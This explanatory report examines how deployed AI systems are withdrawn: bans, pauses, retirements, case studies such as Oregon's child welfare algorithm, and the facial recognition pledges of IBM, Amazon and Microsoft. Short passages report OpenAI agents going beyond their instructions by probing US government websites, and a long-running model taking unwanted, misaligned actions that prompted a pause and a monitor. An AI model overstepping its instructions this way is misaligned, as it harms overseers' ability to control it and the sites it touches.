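# Rolling back deployed AI systems: what happened to the bans, pauses and withdrawals

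## What counts as a rollback, and what it means for one to hold

Companies, governments and courts sometimes take an AI system out of use after people have begun to rely on it. A city may cancel a contract, or a software company may switch off a model that other firms have built products on. Some systems stay off for good, and others come back within months. Some have such lasting effects that switching them off changes little for the people they affected. Part of the case for releasing AI early is that a developer can watch what a system does and withdraw it if it does harm, so that case depends on how well withdrawals work.

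### Four terms, and some neighbours

A rollback ends or reverses the use of a deployed AI system, temporarily or permanently. "Deployed" means that people are using the system for real work, whether customers, officials or the developer's own staff. Twitter's image cropping is a simple example. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against harmful algorithms, describes how users began testing whether the cropping was racially biased. Twitter promised to work on the problem and later stopped using the algorithm.

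A moratorium is a declared pause on selling or using a kind of system, with an end date or an end condition. The promises that suppliers of police facial recognition made in 2020 are a well-known case. A decision announced as a ban can also be a moratorium. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it had "banned" the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition, but the prohibition runs for five years.

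A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned its city employees from using facial recognition. Johnson and colleagues cite this as an example of a ban that a city can pass before the technology is in use. A ban therefore counts as a rollback only where someone has to stop something they were already doing.

Retirement is a developer's withdrawal of a model from a product or service, usually in favour of a newer one. It does not require a fault or a complaint. Firms can expect six months' notice before OpenAI retires a generally available model. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications cope with such changes, gives the notice period as 60 days for Anthropic's models and as little as two weeks for previews. The provider alone sets these periods. Between the announcement and the withdrawal, a model is "deprecated" but still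 works, so the two terms must be kept apart to establish the day on which its use stopped. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for judging what providers disclose about deployed models, including whether a provider formally defines terms such as active, deprecated and retired.

Researchers have mostly studied abandonment, which differs slightly from rollback. Johnson and colleagues define it as a decision, by people with jurisdiction over a system, to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. They separate abandonment from repair, in which the owner changes the system and keeps it running. They class Epic's overhaul of its sepsis prediction model, which several hundred US hospitals used, as repair, because Epic released a second version after outside investigators found flaws in the first. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026)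 drop the condition about harm and count a system as abandoned when an organisation stops building or using it for any reason, including cost. Unlike rollback, both definitions include projects cancelled before anyone used them. Rollback includes temporary withdrawals, whereas Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that their owners had only updated or later brought back.

Pausing the training of new models or delaying their release is not a rollback, because neither takes a working product away from the public. In late September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months and noted that the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both called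 for a slowdown. Days later, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rollbacks are harder because customers who have built a business around a product may need compensation or a replacement, and GPT-6.1 Astra had no such customers.

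### Who can end a system's use

The power to end a system's use is usually split among several parties, who separately control the software, the contract, the permission to use the system, and the data.

The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, can stop answering requests or restrict how the model is used. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures ranging from blocking particular users, through limits on how often people may use a model, which features they get and what they may use it for, to complete shutdown. In one hypothetical scenario, a company finds that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign and restores an old cap on requests per hour, while exempting customers such as emergency services. That would be a partial rollback. All these measures depend on the developer keeping control of access,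 and O'Brien and colleagues say such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open weights, meaning trained parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download and run.

The supplier may be the developer or a separate company that sells the developer's work. It can refuse to renew a contract, refuse to sell to a class of customer, or cut off the service if the contract allows. The customer can stop using the product at any time, though it may still owe what it agreed to pay. Oregon's Department of Human Services did this when it dropped a tool that screened calls about child welfare. But a customer can end only its own use of a product. When Palo Alto gave up PredPol, a product that forecasts where crime will occur, the company still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, as Johnson and colleagues report.

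Legislatures, from city councils to national parliaments, can forbid a use of an AI system even when the supplier and the customer both want it to continue. The relevant laws that Johnson and colleagues found all targeted the use of a technology rather than its development, so a supplier whose product is banned in one city can still sell it in another.

A regulator also controls permission, though it normally enforces existing laws against a named company, as with Rite Aid. A court similarly controls permission for the parties before it. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system that had wrongly flagged thousands of low-income residents for benefit fraud, because the system violated their right to privacy. In Arkansas, a state court invalidated an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care. The state, not the vendor interRAI, had to pay the resulting settlement.

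Any of these parties may control the data. A customer that cancels a contract may leave years of records on the supplier's servers. Regulators and courts can order a company to delete the data it holds, but a council that votes to switch off a system has not dealt with its records unless the vote also covers them.

### The claim that deployment is reversible

Developers use the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems step by step and learning from what happens. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, posted in early 2025, argues that if AI progresses gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in real use, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company contrasted this with its earlier caution over GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to release in full.

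The current general statement of the policy came later, in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has worked out, though not its only safety strategy, and widens it to include society's need to contend with each new level of capability. He also promises that "we will learn quickly and course-correct". Neither this document nor the earlier one explains what correcting course involves once people are using a product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from July, comes closest. It says that besides testing a model before release, a developer has to monitor it in use, have safeguards that can step in, and keep "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the company's safeguards from training through deployment.

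The general claim is that a developer can release a system, watch it, and withdraw it if it does harm. There is a good argument for the first two steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even thorough testing before release will miss some dangers. Some risks arise only once a model interacts with other systems and hostile users, and others take a long time to develop. Users may also find ways to make a model more capable after its release, for example by connecting it to outside tools. If they are right, somebody has to watch deployed systems.

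The same argument, though, puts a great deal of weight on the withdrawal. The more a developer relies on finding faults after release, the more it needs to be able to undo a release. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the 2025 post from a related direction. He argued, Fortune (2025) reported, that it subtly tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer that waits for evidence of that kind will start its withdrawals late, when more people depend on the system and there is more to undo. (Decision theorists have a formal account of what it is worth to keep a choice reversible.)

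### Four tests

Whether a rollback held is really four questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Did the use stop? An announcement or a vote is not yet a stop.
2. Did the stop last, for as long as the people who ordered it said it would?
3. Did the withdrawn function stay withdrawn, or did a substitute (another supplier, agency or product) take it over?
4. Did anyone undo the residue, meaning what remains after a withdrawal: copies, data, trained models, past decisions and changed habits?

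Suppose a town buys software that scores housing benefit claims for fraud risk, and its benefits office suspends payment on every claim with a high score. In the first year, 300 families lose their payments. A local newspaper discovers that the software gives high scores to people who have moved house often, and on 1 April the council orders the office to switch it off. The office complies, and its logs show no claims scored from that day on. A reporter covering the story that week would have described the shutdown as a success.

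By June the office has a backlog, and a manager signs up for a credit agency's screening product, which also counts changes of address. In October, after an election, a new council turns the original software back on with the same settings. The 300 suspended claims have stayed suspended, because the April order dealt only with future scoring. The supplier has kept its copy of the town's records and used them to train the version it is now selling to the next town. The council had meant to stop using the software permanently, but the stop lasted six months, a substitute brought the same fault back after two, and nobody repaid the families.

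Each of these failures takes different evidence to detect. The logs would show the stop, and the council's minutes would show the restart. But the credit agency's product would appear only in the purchasing records, and the families would appear only in the case files.

A five-year prohibition that expires on schedule counts as having lasted. Not every replacement counts as a substitute, however. After courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, officials had to build a new process, for instance by training human assessors. The work continued, but the officials had not simply bought the same function from another supplier. Among AI developers, the more likely problem is a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons may lose customers to companies that keep theirs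 available, in which case the risk moves to those companies too.

Decisions already made with a system are the hardest thing to undo, and often nobody tries. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who abandoned a system after deployment did not, in most cases, reconsider those decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues know, Oregon did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed. By contrast, after protests over algorithmically assigned A-level grades, UK exam boards withdrew the grades and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

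### When a rollback ought to end

A rollback that ends early has failed to last, but ending it may have been right. In the town example, restarting in October would have been reasonable if the council had commissioned an audit over the summer, the supplier had removed the score for moving house, and the auditors had rechecked a sample of old claims and found that the errors were gone. It would also have been reasonable if the audit had shown that the newspaper had misread the figures and the fault had never existed. The original restart was a bad decision because nothing had changed except the council.

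Chappidi and Singh argue that abandonment is not inherently good or bad, because an organisation may also abandon a well-designed system that would have brought benefits. O'Brien and colleagues treat recovery as an ordinary stage of responding to an incident, in which the developer repairs the model, restores the service and reviews what went wrong. In their scenario of the destabilisation campaign, the company lifts its cap on requests after several months, once it has identified and restricted the people responsible.

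OpenAI described a real case of this in July 2026. Its staff had been using a model built to work on its own for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole course of action and can halt it. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

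On this account, the pause ended because the company had at least largely fixed the fault. The pause was also about as easy as a rollback gets, because the users were OpenAI's own employees, the company controlled the servers, and no outside customers could switch to a rival. OpenAI chose the situations to replay and graded the results itself, so outsiders have only its word that the repair was good enough to justify turning the model back on.

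## How often AI systems are withdrawn, and what brings it about

Nobody knows what share of deployed AI systems their owners later withdraw, because no complete register of AI systems exists. Researchers have collected individual cases instead. Three teams have published sizeable collections, which differ on why systems come out of use, largely because the teams looked in different places.

### Three collections of cases

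Chappidi and Singh started from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. One field in the database describes how the developer or operator responded, and they searched that field for thirteen words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped". They read the 143 matching entries and the linked news coverage, and classified 91 as abandonments, about 4% of the database. In 77 of the 91 (85%), people were already using the system when its owner abandoned it.

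The 52 discarded entries would help show whether rollbacks last, but the paper does not break them down. Some did not involve an AI system, such as scams that falsely claimed to use AI. Many others were excluded because the owner had not really abandoned the system. Chappidi and Singh's examples include Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. Malta paused a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm but kept selling the rest.

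To find campaigns against algorithms, Johnson and colleagues read every incident posted before 2024 in three databases, including AIAAIC, consulted experts, and ran extra searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. From the cases where critics had called for an algorithm's abandonment, they chose 40 to study closely. In 24 of the 40, the owner had abandoned the algorithm by the time they wrote up the study. This 60% is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed, because they picked cases to cover a range of fields, favoured those with plenty of public documentation, and stopped adding more once new cases no longer turned up new themes. Not all 24 cases were rollbacks, either. For example, Missouri published a home care algorithm for comment, outside researchers found that it would cut off many residents, and the state dropped it before anyone's care depended on it.

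In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues counted 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They found the cases between February and September 2020 by asking experts in each country and searching news reports and government documents. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, and 12 dealt with welfare and benefits. Public bodies stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that came before any known use. Redden and colleagues warn that police in some of those places may already have tried the technology through outside services such as Clearview AI, so a few of the 18 may be rollbacks.

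Adding the three totals would count some systems more than once. The Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, for example, appears in both Johnson's and Redden's collections, and two of the three teams drew on the same database.

### Why owners stop

In the incident database, harm dominates. Chappidi and Singh found that ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments. Bias or discrimination came up in 41 of these and privacy or security also in 41. Criticism from the public, experts or journalists played a part in 48 cases, legal concerns in 38 and technical problems in 26. A shortage of money or expertise appeared in only four. (The paper's text and its summary table disagree on some of these counts. The widest gap is for organisational causes such as a change of priorities, which the text puts at three cases and the table at ten.)

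Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems, and got very different answers. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five more that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Difficulties in development, such as missing data or poor performance, were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases. Lack of resources and organisational problems were each a factor in nine, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in one. One organisation stopped building its own language model because it had too little data and computing power, its customers did not want the product, and buying an existing tool was easier.

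The survey is better evidence about unfinished projects than about rollbacks, because only one respondent with an abandoned project said it ended at deployment. That project, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, was dropped because of worries about misinformation and overreliance, low uptake in a pilot, a slow schedule and changed priorities. Even so, the survey shows what a database of controversies is likely to miss, since a firm that drops a working system because it costs too much has not caused an incident. An owner under criticism may also prefer to talk about cost. When Stanford took its language model Alpaca offline, critics had objected to its misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the expense of maintaining it.

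Redden and colleagues searched for more than scandals, and the most common reason they list is that officials doubted the system worked. A system could be listed under several reasons, so the rows below overlap.

| Factor in the decision to cancel or pause | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
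| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Supplier's decision to withdraw the system | 3 | 5% |

"Legal action" here covers nine cases in which a city council passed a ban and ten legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded when Redden and colleagues wrote. The few procurement cases show how a purchase can make it harder to withdraw a system later. Indiana bought an automated benefits system that did not work as promised, and thousands of people lost food stamps, health cover or other support. The contract still bound the state, which fought a long court case with its supplier.

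Outside pressure was common for systems already in use. Of the 31 that public bodies stopped after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge. These figures don't show whether publicity makes withdrawal more likely, because Redden and colleagues collected only cancelled or paused systems, not those that attracted the same coverage and stayed in use. Some of their cases suggest that publicity can take a long time to work. Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering supposed welfare debts, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press reports and legal challenges.

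### The course of a campaign

Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that survived, so they could compare campaigns that succeeded with those that had not. They divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some campaigns skip one.

Discovery is when people learn that an algorithm exists, or that it does harm. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began a trial of software that predicts where crime will occur. Residents found out in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an evaluation of it. Critics then move to diagnosis, gathering evidence by testing the algorithm or finding out who designed it and how. This can be difficult without access. Spain's interior ministry declined requests for an audit of its tool for assessing the risk of further domestic violence, so the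 Eticas Foundation, a non-profit, interviewed women it had been used to assess.

Dissemination means spreading the criticism. In Pittsburgh, students filed records requests and, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, collected 3,600 signatures. Dialogue is the exchange between critics and the owner, and it often begins with a denial. When an activist posted screenshots of harmful dieting advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an association vice-president accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation. Johnson and colleagues found that disputes settled in private were less likely than public ones to end in a withdrawal or even a fix.

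At the decision phase, the owner can repair the algorithm, leave it alone or abandon it, and a court, regulator or legislature can force the owner to abandon it. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems in the collection, and few publicly explained why. The death phase covers the move to another way of working, any attempt to compensate people, and sometimes continued use elsewhere, as when the maker of the crime-forecasting product PredPol renamed itself and carried on selling.

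These phases can take days or years. The eating disorders association announced Tessa's shutdown two days after the activist's post, though the chatbot had been running for 15 months. Pittsburgh took 20 months after the researchers' publication to say that its trial had ended, and its council passed a ban three months later. In Jordan, after complaints about an algorithm that selects poor families for cash payments, the government stopped using it to set the size of payments but kept using it to decide who was eligible. It was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote, more than four years after its launch.

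### What makes a withdrawal faster or slower

Johnson and colleagues found the clearest difference between products that people use themselves and systems that an organisation uses on them. Consumer products were withdrawn more quickly, because someone talking to a chatbot knows it is there, can see its mistakes and can stop using it, while someone whose benefits depend on a hidden score may not know the score exists. The Korean start-up Scatter Lab pulled its chatbot Lee-Luda about 20 days after launch, and Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days.

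Withdrawal also depends on how much an organisation relies on the system. Organisations can usually withdraw a chatbot without changing much else, but a benefits office has staff and procedures built around its algorithm, as officials in Arkansas and Idaho found when courts ruled against their home care algorithms. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for a back-up before they need one.

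If an agency announces its plans for a system, critics can examine it before it harms anyone, as they did in Missouri. Independent audits were especially effective at getting systems withdrawn, but auditors must be able to run the algorithm or at least obtain realistic data about the people it affects. Press coverage and viral posts then put pressure on the owner to respond. A clear statement of a system's purpose can also help its critics. The backers of one rent-setting algorithm valued it partly because human leasing agents had "too much empathy" to raise rents, which gave opponents something specific to attack.

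The last factor is the law. Passing a new ban took much less time and money than persuading a court to apply an old law to an algorithm. Liability rules also matter, because a supplier that pays nothing when a customer loses in court has little reason to withdraw the product elsewhere.

These comparisons are qualitative, and the factors tend to occur together. Consumer chatbots tend to be visible, easy to test and easy to switch off, while government scoring systems tend to be hidden, hard to test and deeply embedded. Forty hand-picked cases are not enough to tell which factor matters most. The algorithm that assigned British A-level grades in 2020 is an exception. University places depended on it, which should have made it slow to withdraw, but the exam boards replaced its grades within about a week. Every student could see their own grade, so hundreds of thousands of people outside the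 boards could see the problem without an audit. The boards also had teachers' assessments to fall back on. A ready alternative may matter more than how deeply an algorithm is embedded, although one case is not enough to establish this.

### Oregon's child welfare tool

From December 2018, an algorithm helped screeners at Oregon's child abuse hotline decide whether to pass a report of suspected abuse to investigators or close it. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, the algorithm combined the new report with a year and a half of the department's records, drew on more than a hundred variables, and gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated how likely the child was to appear in another report sent for investigation within two years, and the other how likely the state was to remove the child from home in that time. A "fairness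 correction" was meant to reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the tool's errors. Screeners were to weigh the scores alongside their own judgement. Eleven of them tried the tool first, and by July 2019 about 90% had completed the training and were using it.

The press story usually linked to the end of Oregon's algorithm was about a different one. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), dated 29 April, examined the algorithm that had inspired Oregon's, which was used in the county around Pittsburgh and had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, then asked state officials about racial bias. On 19 May the department emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using Oregon's algorithm at the end of June, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool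 used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022).

Johnson and colleagues use this sequence to show how press coverage can help get an algorithm withdrawn. They put the gap between the story and the decision at two weeks, though it was 20 days, and they call the tool a pilot, though most screeners had been using it for nearly three years. More importantly for their argument, Oregon had begun work on a replacement long before the story appeared. The Oregon Department of Human Services had been developing a method called Structured Decision Making with an outside organisation, Evident Change, since 2020, according to its *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024*.

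The department's explanations leave the cause unclear. Its email cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. Its spokesman told Ho and Burke that the algorithm would "no longer be necessary" because it could not work with the new screening process, and he would not elaborate on the disparities. He also said that officials had long been considering a change, but had decided only recently that the new process would replace the algorithm completely. The story or the senator may have been decisive, but may equally have affected only the timing of the decision, or nothing at all. A researcher sorting this case by cause could reasonably file it under racial bias, pressure from the press or a planned change of procedure.

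The replacement came into use in August 2022. It gives screeners definitions and examples, based on Oregon law, to help them decide whether a report amounts to an allegation of abuse and how quickly to respond. It supports the same decision as the algorithm did, but the department describes it as a guide to applying the law, not a forecast of a child's future. The Oregon Department of Human Services (2026) reported that it was still updating the method in the first quarter of 2026. By then the replacement had been in use for about as long as the algorithm had, which suggests that the withdrawal lasted.

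A second Oregon algorithm was meant to help decide when foster children could return to their families. The department had paused its pilot months before the email because the data were inadequate. In June 2022 researchers were still reworking the model, and the spokesman did not expect the pause to end soon. Whether the project counts as abandoned or revived depends on what happened next.

### What the counts cannot show

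The 4% of database entries that Chappidi and Singh classed as abandonments is a share of reported controversies, not a rate of withdrawal for AI systems in general. The count includes a case only if a contributor recorded how the owner responded, and it misses quiet withdrawals. There could be a great many of these if cost and changing priorities end deployed systems as often as they ended the projects in the survey.

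Johnson and colleagues' count of abandoned systems is also a poor measure of how much use stopped. They treat a product as one system however many customers use it, and count it as abandoned if at least one of them drops it. PredPol is therefore among their 24 abandoned systems, despite its many other contracts. This way of counting is reasonable for studying how campaigns work, since each campaign usually targets one customer.

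None of the three studies reports the share of rollbacks that lasted. Redden and colleagues counted paused and cancelled systems together and finished their search in 2020. Chappidi and Singh removed the systems they knew had come back, so suspensions look more lasting in their 91 cases than they are in general. They discarded 52 of 143 entries, so the revived systems they identified made up at most 36% of the total. The true figure must be lower, because some of the 52 did not involve AI systems or involved only updates. The 36% also excludes systems that returned after October 2025 or came back without attracting attention.

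Some withdrawn systems are likely to return. Many of the practitioners in the survey expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects, given "more time" in one case and "better employee bandwidth" in another. To find out how often systems return, researchers would have to follow every suspended system in the database, including the ones Chappidi and Singh discarded, and check regularly whether anyone had turned it back on.

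## Suppliers' promises on police facial recognition since 2020

In the cases that Redden and colleagues collected, suppliers seldom withdrew a system on their own initiative. But within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on facial recognition. A police officer had murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis two weeks earlier, and people were protesting across the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of other groups had already asked Amazon in May 2018 to stop selling the technology to government agencies, according to the ACLU's Crockford and Takei.

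Facial recognition software measures faces and estimates how alike they are. In a typical investigation, an officer submits a photo of an unknown suspect and the software searches a database, such as a set of mugshots, for similar faces. This is called one-to-many matching. A false match can send police after the wrong person. In a 2018 ACLU test, Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the match threshold too low, according to *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020).

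### The wording in June 2020

In a letter to five Democratic members of Congress, IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". The company said it would not condone using any technology, including other companies' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of human rights. It also called for a "national dialogue on whether and how" US police should use facial recognition.

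The letter did not define "general purpose", and many readers took the promise to be broader than it was. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) kept the qualifier in its text but dropped it from the headline. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* that IBM would also stop researching the technology. A year later, Crockford and Takei remembered the promise as one to stop making and selling such systems altogether.

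Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon published a two-paragraph statement titled *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. It paused "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" but let groups that use Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children continue. Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but did not make the pause depend on Congress doing so.

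Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at an online event the next day that the company would "not sell facial-recognition technology to police departments in the United States" until there was a national law, "grounded in human rights", to govern it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
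| Product | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Facial recognition technology |
| Customers | All | Police | US police departments |
| Uses | All | All | All |
| End condition | None | One year | A national law grounded in human rights |

None of the companies offered outsiders a way to check compliance. IBM's letter called for audits of AI systems used in law enforcement, but these were to test for bias, not IBM's compliance with its own promise.

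### Amazon's pause

Amazon narrowed its promise almost at once. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced the change through archived copies of the company's service terms. A copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the pause, and by 26 June the terms included it but limited it to criminal investigations.

The terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, updated in May 2026 still included the limit. They describe a moratorium on the use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for finding missing persons. This is narrower than the promise Amazon announced, which would also rule out a police department using Rekognition to check its own staff's faces at the door.

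Amazon's pause has lasted far longer than the company first said it would. In May 2021, three weeks before the pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon gave no reason or new end date, as Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* noted. The company also set no condition for ending the pause, so it can end it whenever it likes.

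In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting Project Tyr, which would use Amazon's Rekognition. According to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, the department wrote in its inventory of AI systems that the FBI would customise the software to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", but did not mention facial recognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI had access to Rekognition's facial recognition features.

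S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York privacy group, condemned Amazon for breaking its moratorium. Amazon said it was "false" to suggest that it had relaxed the pause, which it described in the narrow wording of its terms. It also pointed out that Rekognition has many features that do not analyse faces. This is true, and customers need separate permissions for some of them. Computer Weekly explained that a customer can use the software to label a gun or a car without getting any information about faces. The disclosure therefore does not show that the FBI compared faces, although the bureau had reportedly tested Rekognition for that purpose in a pilot that began in 2018.

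Even if the FBI had compared faces, it might not have broken Amazon's terms. They set separate rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, a definition that seems to fit the FBI. For example, a trained person must review a match before the agency acts on it in a way that affects someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publicly disclose its use of facial recognition. The moratorium covers only "police departments", which those clauses do not define. When Computer Weekly asked whether the pause extended to federal agencies, Amazon repeated the moratorium's wording. The rules for agencies may predate the pause, since Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had revised its law enforcement terms in early 2020. Their presence is therefore not evidence that any agency is using this gap in the moratorium.

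Charles Forrest, a former employee, made a more serious allegation in a case under Britain's whistleblower law, claiming that Amazon had sold Rekognition to British police. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, his documents say that the UK's Police National Database had run the technology against millions of mugshots and that police body cameras used it too. Amazon first stressed that a self-imposed moratorium is not a legal obligation, and later denied having breached the pause. Biometric Update had not verified the documents and thought some wrongly treated any purchase from AWS as a purchase of Rekognition. If the mugshot claim is true, Amazon probably broke even the narrow promise, because its terms do not limit the pause to the United States. The tribunal had yet to rule on Forrest's dismissal when Biometric Update reported the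 case.

Amazon enforces the pause itself. In a 2022 statement to shareholders, it promised to suspend or end a customer's access "if we determine" that the customer is breaking the rules, but it is less clear how Amazon would find out. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The police pause does not cover military customers, but AWS responded that it could not see what its customers run, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. If that is also true of police customers, Amazon would have to rely on their disclosures, complaints or leaks to detect a breach.

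### IBM's return through the Home Office

On 28 June 2023, IBM's British subsidiary signed a contract to run a biometric matching platform for the UK Home Office. The Home Office's (2023) award notice divides the work into five stages. The early stages cover fingerprint searches for the police. Stage 3 moves immigration records to the new platform and adds a face-matching algorithm, and stage 5 is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The notice put the contract's value at £65.7 million, later corrected to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. The contract runs for five years, with options for three more, so it was still in its initial term in December 2026.

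The platform does one-to-many matching, which IBM itself had described in September 2020 as the kind of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling and other abuses (Wilding, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). That year IBM had also asked the US government for export controls to stop foreign buyers using the technology for repression. Campaigners at Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK said the contract was incompatible with IBM's promises.

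IBM's spokesman denied any conflict. He told Wilding that the company still did not offer "general purpose" facial recognition, and that the platform compares suspects with stored fingerprints and photos. It cannot take in video, which a system typically needs to pick faces out of a crowd.

The point about video is a reasonable answer to the charge of mass surveillance, at least of the live kind, but it does less to settle whether IBM kept the rest of its promise. IBM did not leave facial recognition, although the headlines of 2020 had said it would. Whether it broke its written promise is hard to say. A platform built to one government's specification is arguably not "general purpose", but IBM's letter did not define the term, and Biometric Update found that an IBM policy paper used it without specifically defining it. Without a definition, IBM could describe almost any sale as consistent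 with the promise.

### Microsoft's refusal

Microsoft's promise required the least change. Smith said the company was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). No department had to switch anything off, so the promise covered only future sales and was not strictly a rollback.

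Microsoft has since tightened its commitment. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition services and gave existing customers a year to get approval, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Its current access rules prohibit use "by or for" US police departments, which also rules out a contractor running searches for a department. A promise not to "sell" to the police might have allowed that. The stated rules no longer mention a national law as the condition for ending the restriction.

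Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, which governs the company's main face analysis service, also forbids police worldwide to use real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. This covers the use of a patrol officer's body camera to check passers-by against a list of suspects. In 2024 Microsoft added a similar rule to its terms for Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft has also said that it turned down a California police department that wanted live facial recognition in its body and dashboard cameras. That refusal may have come before the promise, but it shows that the company had given up a sale.

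These rules have a gap much like Amazon's. When Wilding asked about the policy in 2023, Microsoft's spokeswoman pointed to a web page that banned use by "state or local police" but not by federal agencies.

Microsoft, however, starts enforcement earlier than Amazon does. It offers the service only to customers who work directly with its account teams. These customers must state their intended use and pass vetting, and they may have to reconfirm their answers later. A police department that gave its real name and purpose should be refused before it could run any searches. Anyone can report suspected abuse through an online portal, but Microsoft decides whom to approve and how to respond to reports, and outsiders cannot inspect its customer list.

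### The law that two companies were waiting for

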